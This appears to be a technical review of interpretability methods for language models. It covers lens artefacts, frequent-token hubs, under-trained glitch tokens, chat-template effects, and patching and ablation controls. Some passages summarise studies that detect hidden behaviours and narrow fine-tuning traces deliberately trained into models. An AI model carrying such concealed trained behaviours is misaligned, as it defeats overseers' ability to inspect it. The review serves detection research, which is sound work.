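A common word or newline near the top of a list may also be a normal part of the model's output. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) tested this at the last layer, where no lens is involved. They ran 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections through five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, and looked at the ten most probable next tokens for each context. They called a token a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of these lists.

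Every model had at least one hub that appeared in more than 10,000 lists per collection, or a fifth of the contexts. The leading hubs were newlines, commas, "the", "and" and "in". On the Pile10k collection, the newline was the top hub in four of the five models. A newline that keeps appearing among a lens's top candidates near the end of the network may therefore accurately reflect the output.

Hubs can arise from geometry alone. In high-dimensional spaces, distances between points tend to become almost equal, and a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling them. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this effect can't be the cause of hubs when a model ranks tokens by probability. They treat 1 − p as the distance between a context and a token with probability p. Over a vocabulary of v tokens, the average distance is always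 1 − 1/v, because the probabilities add up to one. The variance of the distances equals the average squared difference between the probabilities and a uniform distribution, so it is zero only when the model gives every token the same probability.

The hubs instead followed word frequency. In every model and collection, how often a hub appeared in the model's predictions correlated with how often it appeared in that collection, at 0.63 or higher. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with word frequencies from Pile10k but 0.25 with those from a collection of books. So the model adjusts its common predictions to the type of text it is given, in addition to any constant effect of outlier dimensions.

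Pythia's top predictions on Pile10k were also correct more often when they were hubs (39%) than when they were other tokens (28%), and the other models and collections showed the same pattern. Frequent tokens are easier to guess, so this doesn't show that favouring them improves accuracy, but it does show that hub predictions aren't noise at the output. The same can't be assumed for an intermediate readout, because ordinary training only rewards the final predictions.

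Nielsen and colleagues also compared the unembedding vectors with each other by Euclidean distance. The hubs in this comparison were junk tokens and no longer followed frequency. In Pythia they were newlines combined with long runs of spaces, in OPT they included a padding marker and "madeupword0000", and in Llama-3-8B they were scraps of code and rows of block characters. These tokens look a lot like the strange ones in lens readouts, but they result from the choice of distance measure. The standard lenses use inner products, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it matters for anyone who decodes a state by finding the nearest unembedding vector.

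### Subtracting an average or a frequency

The simplest correction is to average the states at one layer over many texts and subtract that average from each state before decoding. This needs no training, only one pass of the model over each text. Belrose and colleagues considered a similar correction, a logit lens that adds a learned constant to each state to approximate the average contribution of later layers. They then also added the matrix, because a constant can't correct for drift.

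Researchers often do something equivalent by decoding the difference between two states, which cancels whatever they share. In the toy example, (6, 2) minus (6, 0) gives (0, 2). *U-Space* uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one of which makes the model uncertain in a particular way. The J-lens decoded the differences between their states as words that fit the type of uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. *U-Space* doesn't decode the individual states, so its results can't show how much the subtraction helped.

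The "template lens" results from Gurnee and colleagues give little evidence about what centring the states would do, because the method, as described, centres only the word vectors. They built the lens for about 12,700 words by averaging the states that come just before each word and subtracting the average for all other words. A small set of words still ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts where they weren't relevant, and the researchers ended up filtering them out. Subtracting the same vector from every word's vector lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. In the toy example, the tag would still beat the content word by 3 points.

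Centring also has drawbacks. The average depends on the texts, so if every text is a chat, subtracting it removes whatever the model represents about being in a chat. And the model may use the offset. At the last layer of Pythia-12B, for example, subtracting all of it would remove most of the push towards common words, and the readout would no longer match the model's output.

Another option is to subtract the logarithm of each token's frequency from its score, so that a token ranks highly only if the state gives it a higher score than its frequency would predict. Published comparisons of lenses don't seem to include this correction. It could replace common tokens such as "the" at the top of the list with strings that nobody writes, because it raises the scores of the rarest tokens most. A token that makes up 5% of all text gains 3 points. A token that never occurs needs a nominal frequency,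 because zero has no logarithm. If that frequency is one in a billion, the value Nielsen and colleagues add in their plots, the token gains almost 21 points.

It also needs a suitable reference text, as the difference between correlations of 0.71 and 0.25 shows, and it penalises common words even when they are correct. In the GPT-2 replication, the model's answer ranked far lower without the constant that favours common tokens.

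### The tuned lens and its shortcut

The tuned lens corrects both the offset and the drift. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that it was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens per model. The trained maps can often be reused. Those for the original Llama 13B worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

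The drawback of the tuned lens is its training goal. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out a concept without outputting it, such as a planned rhyme or the intermediate step of a two-step question. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six. It was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and word associations, but much better on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last overall because it tended to skip ahead to the answer.

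On poetry and word associations, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. Where the researchers read the states, the next token was a newline in the poems and a period in the association prompts. A lens trained to predict the next token should rank those tokens first. The J-lens could recover a planned word from the same states. So a top-ranked formatting token can be a correct prediction and still hide what the model is computing.

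The order reverses if the aim is to predict the output. The tuned lens then does best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Neither comparison measures how often junk tokens rank first.

### The J-lens and its refinements

The J-lens accounts for how later layers transform a state, but it handles the shared offset poorly, as in the toy example. A result in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* makes the problem more precise. If h is a state with average μ, and y is the average of the final-layer states from that position onward, the best linear prediction of y is:

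prediction = average of y + W(h − μ)

The paper proves that the averaged Jacobian J equals the ideal matrix W if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. But the J-lens computes Jh, without subtracting μ from the state or adding the average of y. Even when J equals W, the result therefore differs from the best linear prediction by Jμ minus the average of y. This vector is the same for every input at a given layer, so it raises some tokens' scores and lowers others regardless of the text.

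Real states aren't exactly Gaussian, and later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources shrank from the early layers towards the output. The same paper finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's total strength, so averaging over all positions mixes in a lot of noise. Using only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at reading out correct intermediate concepts.

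Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from excluding positions where the next token isn't a letter or digit, or from excluding the first several positions of each text. The first result suggests that formatting positions aren't the source of the noise. The readouts sometimes contained more noisy artefacts when they measured effects on the last layer instead of the one before it, possibly because the last layer mostly fine-tunes the next-token probabilities. Their default lens for Sonnet 4.5 therefore stops one layer early.

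The clearest sign that the J-lens can itself produce recurring tokens comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues. They trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, took the main directions in which its weights had changed, and checked how highly the logit lens and the J-lens each ranked a word that names the behaviour. The J-lens gave the word a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely gave a better rank when they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. These directions are weight differences and lack the shared offset that hidden states have, so the unrelated tokens here probably come from the J-lens matrix.

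The study also tested a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey called the J++-lens. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each, and combines the results with weights that can be negative. The fitting chooses weights that make the lens reveal known intermediate steps, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The method also computes the Jacobians in a way that keeps noise from building up from layer to layer. With this lens, the target word ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and reached the top ten in 11. Results were mixed when the researchers decoded differences between activations instead of weights.

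This improvement requires labelled examples, whereas the J-lens needs only ordinary text. The J++-lens partly reflects which concepts its designers chose as test cases, and it could suppress an uninformative token that the model does use. The R-lens has less support so far, since *U-Space* found no benefit from it in early layers on that paper's task.

None of these studies counts how often HTML tags, special tokens or other uninformative tokens stay at the top after each correction. For the tags and code in Gemma's early layers, the missing experiment would take little compute. It would subtract the average state at each layer and apply the same J-lens again. If "comfortable" still decoded to a closing HTML tag, the tag would have to come from the J-lens matrix or from something specific to that state, rather than from a shared offset.

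## Do rare tokens, memorised text or chat templates explain which tokens appear?

A shared offset or a distorting lens can put an irrelevant token at the top of the list, but neither explains why the token is an HTML tag in one model and "the" in another. The token may be one that training barely updated, a fragment of memorised web text, or part of the template used in chat tuning. Each explanation fits some of the reported tokens, and the HTML tags in Gemma fit at least two. Most of the evidence comes from studies of token vectors, model outputs and fine-tuning, because hardly anyone has tested the explanations on lens readouts.

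### How an unused token gets an unusual vector

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it is a piece of the username " TheNitromeFan". The full username is encoded as the longer token, so the piece almost never appears by itself.

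A single document can create such tokens. Land and Bartolo searched the public data behind the StarCoder2 tokenizer and traced several long, rarely trained tokens to one document that repeats Latin placeholder text to illustrate long variable names in Java.

Training still changes the unembedding row of a token that never occurs. At every position, the model learns to raise the score of the actual next token and lower the scores of all the others. With plain gradient descent, one step changes the row w_v of token v as follows:

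change in w_v = η (y_v − p_v) z

Here η is the step size, z is the normalised final state, p_v is the probability the model gave the token, and y_v is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, y_v is always 0, so every step subtracts a little of z from the token's row. All such rows therefore drift in about the same direction, away from the model's average final state.

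If a model has separate input vectors, by contrast, the input vector of a token that never appears in the training text changes only through weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. It ends up close to zero or stays at its small starting value. Many models, including the first Gemma models, use the same matrix for input and output, so the input and output effects combine.

A token can also be common in the input and still look untrained in the output. Land and Bartolo found that the start-of-text marker in the model Jamba had clearly occurred in training, but the highest probability the model gave it was about one in a hundred million. The marker appears only at the start of a text, so the model never has to predict it. Other template markers could have the same problem if the model isn't trained to predict them.

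To see how this could affect a lens, suppose μ is a vector of length 1 along the average final state, and training has left the row of every unused token at roughly −2μ. A final state with a component of 10 along μ gives these tokens a score of −20, so the model practically never outputs them. An early state may lack that component because later layers haven't added it yet. The unused tokens score about 0 in that case, which moves them from the bottom of the list to the middle. If the early state has a component of −2, they score +4 and may reach the top.

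If the hypothesis is right, unused tokens should rise together, with nearly equal scores, and the same ones should appear whatever the text is about.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Glitch tokens became widely known in 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins, and separately Fell, published posts about strings that OpenAI's models couldn't repeat. Many were usernames or pieces of usernames. In 2024, Land and Bartolo turned the search into an automatic method. For models with a shared input and output matrix, they average the rows of entries known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector u. They then compute each token's distance from it:

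distance = 1 − (w_v · u) / (‖w_v‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means the row points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones. For models with separate input vectors, they look for unusually short input vectors. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

The method was checked on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The vector measures tracked how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens, 175 failed the repetition test, and testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found only 16 more. This is strong evidence that tokens seen rarely in training can be recognised from their vectors, although the direct comparison with training counts covers only one model.

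The newest counts come from Tang and colleagues, who also report how many tokens fail at repetition alone, which is closer to the older test:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens that fail repetition | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% | Land and Bartolo |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.1% | Land and Bartolo |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.3% | Land and Bartolo |
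| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% | Land and Bartolo |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% | Land and Bartolo |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% | Tang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% | Tang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% | Tang and colleagues |

The rates of 0.4% and 9.1% for two Llama models with the same vocabulary size come from different tests, so they don't show that under-trained tokens have become twenty times as common. The newer test requires the model to copy the token exactly, while the older one only required it to give the token a probability of at least 1%. The newer test also includes tokens that contain only part of a character, which the 2024 study left out. The model's ability also affects the result. Gemma 2B failed on four times as many tokens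 as Gemma 7B, which has the same vocabulary size.

Glitch tokens persist in current models, however. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. When they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, the models they tested passed the repetition, spelling and length tests for an average of 85% of the glitch tokens. The string hadn't changed, so the problem lies mostly in how the model handles the original token. This result concerns input tokens, while a lens ranks output rows, so it doesn't show that glitch tokens rank high in a lens readout.

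### Do under-trained tokens reach the top of a lens?

Few of the tokens that lens studies report are obviously under-trained. "Garland" is an ordinary name, and "the" and newlines are among the most common tokens. According to Land and Bartolo, severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, so a lens that picked its top token at random would show one in at most about 1% of cells. A much higher share in the early layers would support the hypothesis, but nobody seems to have measured it.

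The unembedding matrix gives some indirect evidence. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied singular value decomposition to it, which splits the matrix into directions ordered by strength. A state with a large component along a strong direction raises the scores of all the tokens at one end of that direction. In GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens at the end of the strongest direction were punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B, they were English words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. Gemma's strongest direction was 3.8 times as strong as its second strongest, compared with 1.9 times in GPT-OSS.

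Under-training fits the geometry better than Miyashita's conclusion that Gemma's training data contained a lot of old printed text. Land and Bartolo had already listed tokens with the long s among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of the same size. The rows of the 20 top tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so they point in almost the same direction, as one would expect if they had drifted together because their tokens never came next in training.

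It's unclear whether Gemma's states favour or suppress these words. Singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so the opposite end, which has a different set of tokens, is just as valid. Measuring each layer's states along this direction would settle the question. If the early states point towards the long-s end and the final states point away from it, that would be the first direct support from a lens readout for the under-trained-token explanation.

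It is unclear whether Gemma's HTML tag tokens are under-trained. When Land and Bartolo first tested the early Gemma models, the tokenizer software split HTML tags into pieces instead of matching them to their special tokens. Google's Gemma team fixed this after Land and Bartolo reported it. If the same splitting happened during training, the tag tokens would have gone almost unused, but whether it did is unclear from the published work. The lens grid with the tags comes from Gemma 3, a later generation. Its weights are open, so the distance measure would be easy to compute for its tag tokens, but no such result seems to be available.

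### Continuations learned from web text

Web pages repeat a lot of material, such as menus, cookie notices, licence texts and markup. A model that learns to predict such pages may learn strong default continuations. "Memorised" can mean that the model reproduces a particular document, or only that it has learned that one token often follows another. The second, weaker kind of memorisation is enough to put an odd token at the top of a lens's output.

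If this explains the readouts, the top token should be one that often follows the current word in the training data. The closing tags in Gemma fit this fairly well. When a web page puts a word in bold or in a heading, the closing tag comes straight after it, so a closing tag is a reasonable prediction after "comfortable" if the model has little other context. In Llama-2, "nt" after "is" would be the same kind of prediction.

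Other readouts from the same model fit less well. A dollar sign and an opening bracket aren't an obvious continuation of "containing". City names also often appear in headings, yet "Dallas" decoded to itself from the first layer on.

No published study appears to have linked an odd lens token to how often it follows the input word in the training data. The frequency comparisons by Gupta and colleagues and by Nielsen and colleagues cover single tokens, but the hypothesis is about pairs. A proper check would take a model with public training data, count how often each top token follows the input word in that data, and compare that count with the counts for other tokens of the same overall frequency.

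The best-studied case of a model falling back on training text involves repeated words. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word, could stop and output memorised training text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, explain why long repetitions have this effect. They prove that as a token is repeated more times after a fixed prefix, the model's state at the last copy approaches its state when given that token alone. Attention spreads over all the copies, so the prefix loses its influence. With a prefix of 10 tokens, 500 copies and equal attention to every position, the prefix gets about 2% of the attention.

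The model then processes the copies like the first token of a text. One or two neurons in an early layer normally give the first token an extremely large state, which makes it an attention sink. The copies activate the same neurons. Yona and colleagues needed 450 copies to produce this effect in LLaMA-1-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their examples, holding the responsible neuron at its ordinary value kept the model on task. This edit changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points in each of the three models tested.

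The evidence that the resulting text is memorised is much weaker. Given 50 copies of "as", Pythia-12B generated an explanation of 3D printing, which Yona and colleagues matched to a web page in the training data. But the match is a paraphrase, and many pages describe 3D printing in similar terms. LLaMA-1, given repetitions of "poem", generated bland sentences about the United States in the nineteenth century. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how the repeated tokens lead to leaked training data.

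They also didn't decode intermediate states into tokens, so the connection to lens artefacts is only an analogy. After long repetitions, as in the early layers on ordinary prompts, the state contains little context, and the model may default to text that is likely anywhere. If the analogy holds, the top tokens in early-layer lists should resemble those a model outputs after long repetitions. This would be easy to check, because both lists can come from the same model.

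### Chat templates as a default

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on conversations, with the same template tokens around every message. The model might therefore learn to predict these tokens everywhere. If so, they should rank highly in the chat model's readouts, even on plain text with no template, but not in the base model's.

Chat templates could explain the apparent chat marker in the Gemma-3-4B-it grid, because that model is chat-tuned. The readouts from GPT-2 and Pythia need another explanation, because both are base models without a chat template.

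Formatting tokens can also acquire a special role without chat tuning, so a newline in a chat model's readout isn't necessarily a product of its chat template. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a base model with 3 million parameters through 50,000 training steps. They measured how strongly the prediction of each token depended on each part of the model, and plotted tokens with similar patterns close together. Some spaces and newlines began to separate from the other tokens between steps 900 and 9,000. Spacing mattered so much partly because the model's tokenizer often makes a single space its own token.

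Templates do strongly affect what chat models output. The Magpie method (2024) gives a chat model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message, and the model writes a plausible user request. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) tested whether text obtained this way comes from the training data. It repeatedly prompted models with template tokens and searched each model's whole post-training dataset for the closest match in meaning to each output. Many outputs were exact or near copies of training examples. The study covers OLMo 2, tuned on example conversations, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, tuned by reinforcement learning.

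These results show that a template elicits the kind of text that appeared with it in training. The lens hypothesis requires the reverse, that ordinary text elicits the template. A model can learn one association without the other.

If chat tuning does change the readouts, the change in Gemma probably comes from the hidden states rather than the unembedding. Miyashita compared the 30 strongest directions of the unembedding in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and found them nearly identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, several directions switched from favouring brackets and punctuation to favouring words from several languages after tuning. The comparison could easily miss a change to the rows of a few template tokens, because it covers only the top 20 tokens in each direction.

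### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can leave a default in a model's states comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated text and subtracted the states:

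δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

They averaged this difference in the middle layer at each of the first five positions. The subtraction cancels any offset that both versions share, so what remains comes from the fine-tuning.

They decoded the difference with the logit lens and Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which token the model outputs next. Patchscope worked better. At the best position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the kind of training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "investments", although the text it was processing was unrelated to finance.

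The difference also contained the format of the training data. When the researchers added it to the states of a model trained on false baking facts and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced something like the title of a baking manual. On average across the models they tested, text produced this way resembled the fine-tuning data far more than the models' normal answers did.

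An AI agent that could see these readouts and send five prompts to each model pair identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the readouts identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

One of the examples also shows that a formatting token can hide useful information if only the top token is recorded. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its top Patchscope token was an arrow, with a probability of 95%, followed by a newline, and "cat" ranked fifth. The Patchscope prompt consists of words joined by arrows, so the arrow probably came from that format.

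Minder and colleagues then tested whether the models use this default. They replaced each fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original model's component and measured how well the resulting model predicted text. In all three models tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. As a control, they replaced components along differences between random pairs of states. This had almost no effect in two of the models and a larger effect in Gemma 3 1B, though still much smaller than the effect of δ. On general text, Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model improved without the component, so the default had been making their predictions worse there. The researchers interpret the default as overfitting, since a model whose training examples all share a topic can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time.

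Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they applied their method to chat-tuned models, even though chat tuning resembles narrow fine-tuning in that every example shares the template. The variety of topics in chat data probably matters. In their narrowly fine-tuned models, adding one part of general text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and with equal parts the agent could no longer identify the topic on average. A model may also not need to represent the template constantly, because the markers are in the input whenever they matter.

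This result counts against the simplest form of the template hypothesis, in which chat tuning adds a constant push towards template tokens. It doesn't rule out a push only after certain words or in certain layers, because the method averages over texts and uses the middle layer. The apparent chat marker in the Gemma grid ranked first only in layers well before the middle.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

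The evidence that under-training or memorised text explains which tokens appear in lens readouts is only correlational, and nobody has measured either correlation on the readouts themselves. The evidence for the template hypothesis includes an intervention, but it tested narrow fine-tuning rather than chat templates.

A useful experiment would apply the same lens to the base and chat versions of one model, on the same texts, with and without the chat template. The explanations predict different results:

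| Comparison | Under-trained tokens | Learned web text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and chat versions, plain text | Same junk tokens in both | Same markup in both | Template tokens in the chat version only |
| Chat version, template added | Little change | Less web markup, because the text now looks like a chat | Template tokens were already high without it |
| Different words in the same sentence | Same tokens throughout | Top token changes with the word | Same template token after most words |

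If template tokens rank highly only when the template is present, the model may just be representing its input. That would be a much weaker finding than evidence that chat tuning has built these tokens into the model as a default.

Researchers also have to vary the lens, because a J-lens or tuned lens fitted on texts with a lot of markup could favour markup whatever the state contains. For each version of the model, base and chat, they could fit one lens on web pages, one on books and one on chats. Applying all six lenses to both versions, with and without the template, would give 24 sets of readouts. If the top tokens change with the fitting texts while the model and input stay the same, they come from the lens. The logit lens needs no fitting, so it could serve as a reference.

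A model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, would suit the experiment best. For each top token, researchers could count how often it occurred in training and how often it followed the input word, then compute its distance from the unused rows. A high distance and a high count after the input word would suggest that the model learned the pairing from web text, while a low distance and a count near zero would suggest under-training.

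Even these counts would only establish a correlation. To show that web markup in the training data causes HTML tags to appear in the readouts, someone would have to train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without the tags, and keep the tag tokens in both vocabularies. If the tags still reached the top of the second copy's readouts, learned markup couldn't be the reason, and under-training would become the more likely explanation.

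## How do patching and ablation show whether such a feature carries load?

A state that decodes to a closing HTML tag may still hold everything the model needs for its answer. Patching in the whole state from another prompt tests whether it does. Ablating only the tag's direction is a separate test of whether that direction affects the output. The two results can differ because the content can lie along one direction while another determines the lens's top token.

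### Copying the whole state

Lincroft and colleagues explain that activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model. In the first two runs, the researcher records what the model does with a source prompt and with a minimally different target prompt. In the third, the researcher runs the target prompt again but replaces the state at one layer and position with the state from the source run. If the answer shifts towards the source prompt's answer, the copied state was enough to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere at that layer.

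The simplest measure is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer switches. For a finer measure, let D be the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the target prompt's answer:

effect = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

An effect of 0 means the copy did nothing, and 1 means the model behaves as it would on the source prompt with respect to these two answers.

Overwriting a state can disturb the model regardless of what the new state contains, so the experiment needs a control that changes the state by the same amount. One option is to add a random vector to the target state, with the same length as the difference between the two states. But a random vector spreads the change evenly over all entries, whereas real states have a few entries that are far larger than the rest. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study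 of a vision model, includes a stricter control that keeps the size of the change in every channel and alters only the signs.

Patching is almost guaranteed to work in early layers. If the two prompts differ in one word, information about that word can reach later positions only through attention to its position. Until that happens, the state there must contain the word in a form that later layers can use, regardless of what a lens shows. The layer at which patching stops working is more informative, because by then the later positions have received the information.

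### Removing one direction

To remove a direction d of length 1, a researcher subtracts the state's component along it:

h' = h − (h · d) d

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists this edit and its opposite, adding a multiple of d. The measure is again the change in the answer or in the logit difference.

Each lens has its own direction for a token. For the logit lens, it is the token's row u in the unembedding matrix, and for the J-lens, it is J_ℓᵀu, scaled to length 1. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it and found an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. In the layers where the HTML tags appear, removing "the tag's direction" can therefore mean either of two almost unrelated edits. If the tag came from a J-lens readout, the J-lens direction is the natural one to remove first.

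Researchers have to measure the effect at the model's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the logit lens captures only a state's direct effect on the output. A tag's direction could add nothing to the tag's final score and still change what later layers compute.

The random control is easy to get wrong. Suppose that the tag's direction accounts for 20% of the state's length. Gemma-3-4B-it's states have 2,560 entries, so a random direction typically accounts for about 2%, and removing it would change the state only a tenth as much. A fair control subtracts the same amount along a random direction r:

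h' = h − (h · d) r

Repeating this with many random directions gives a range of effects to compare against. If removing the tag's direction changes the output no more than these edits do, the experiment gives no evidence that the direction carries load.

Adding a direction is a weaker test than removing one. When Zahedi and colleagues added a word's logit-lens direction to the state at the last position, the word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward. But the added vector was as long as the state itself, so the result shows that the direction can control the output when it is extremely strong, not whether the model relies on it at its normal strength.

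In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the item's representation for that of another item. When they used J-lens directions for the swap, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then built a separate vector for each concept and split it into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder, which contained about 93% of the vector's variance. With edits matched in size, swaps using the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swaps using the remainder in 5%. A large component can therefore have little effect on a task, which is a reason not to assume that a tag matters because it dominates a readout.

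*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports the closest published precedent for removing a junk token's direction. On 25 prompts that Minerva-7B answered falsely, the experiment removed the false token's J-lens direction at every position across a band of middle layers. The model then gave the true answer in 11 cases, while 3 answers got worse. Removing a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction corrected none. The random vector had the same length as the token's direction, but length doesn't affect a projection, so this control may have removed less of the state. Removing the random direction changed 7 of the 25 outputs, compared with 22 for the false token's direction.

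Even an effect well above the random control may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the components found for a different task did nearly as much damage. The difference in lost accuracy averaged only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the selection method. A formatting direction could likewise pass the random control because the model depends on it for almost every task, so the experiment should include several unrelated tasks.

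### Zero, an average or another input's value

Subtracting the whole component sets it to zero, which may be a very unusual value. In the toy state (6, 2) from the discussion of lens errors, the first entry is 6 for every input and points towards the tag, while the second depends on the text. The content makes up 2 / √(6² + 2²) = 0.32 of the state's length. Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 2), which raises the content's share to 1. After normalisation, the next layer receives a content signal about three times as strong as usual, although the content hasn't changed.

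The usual alternatives are the average over many inputs (mean ablation) and the value from a random other input (resample ablation). Suppose that the second entry averages 0 and that another text happens to have −2 there:

| Replacement value | Ablating the first entry | Content's share of the length | Ablating the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original state) | (6, 2) | 0.32 | (6, 2) |
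| Zero | (0, 2) | 1 | (6, 0) |
| Average | (6, 2) | 0.32 | (6, 0) |
| Another input's value | (6, 2) | 0.32 | (6, −2) |

Only zeroing changes the first entry, because its average and its value on any other input are also 6.

The model may still depend on that 6. Suppose again that later layers add −6 to the first entry on every input, so that the content word is normally the output. If a researcher zeroes the first entry before those layers, the final state is (−6, 2). A token with the unembedding vector (−1, 0), which normally scores 0, now scores 6 and becomes the output. Zero ablation therefore makes the output wrong, while mean ablation has no effect. So a model can depend on a feature as a constant even if the feature carries no information about the input.

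Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that ablation causes. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never reached in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention Mary and John and end "Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the component's average value, and 18% as much as its value from another input.

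By this account, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero value itself. Replacing a component's value with one from another input also did more damage than replacing it with the average, presumably because a value from another input carries information about the wrong sentence, like the −2 in the table. Readers of an older ablation study should therefore check which replacement it used before concluding that a component matters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when the rest were zeroed. But the choice doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani zeroed components in their main experiments, and their findings held when they used averages.

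Where a component does vary with the input, the same replacement can remove different amounts of information from different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on one scale by comparing pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false statement. If a component has the value a on one prompt and a' on its partner, a replacement value v corresponds to the dose:

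λ = (2v − a − a') / (a − a')

The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's value gives −1. Suppose a component is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing it with the midpoint, 3, removes the difference between them. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −1.5, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does. For the constant 6 in the toy state, λ is undefined because a equals a' and there is no difference to remove.

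### Words beneath the tags in Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues tested copying whole states and editing single directions in Gemma-3-4B-it, the model whose early layers decoded ordinary words as closing tags. Each prompt had five worked examples followed by a new item, such as a country whose capital the model had to name. They edited the state at that item's position, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model gave the answer for a different item.

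To copy, they overwrote the state with the one from a prompt that differed only in the item. To swap, they removed the component along the old item's direction d_o and added s times as much along the new item's direction d_n:

h' = h − (h · d_o) d_o + s |h · d_o| d_n

They used s = 2 in the main comparison. As a control, they changed the state by the same amount along a random direction. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer, with the J-lens swap at its best layer:

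| Task | J-lens swap | Random edit of the same size | Whole-state copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

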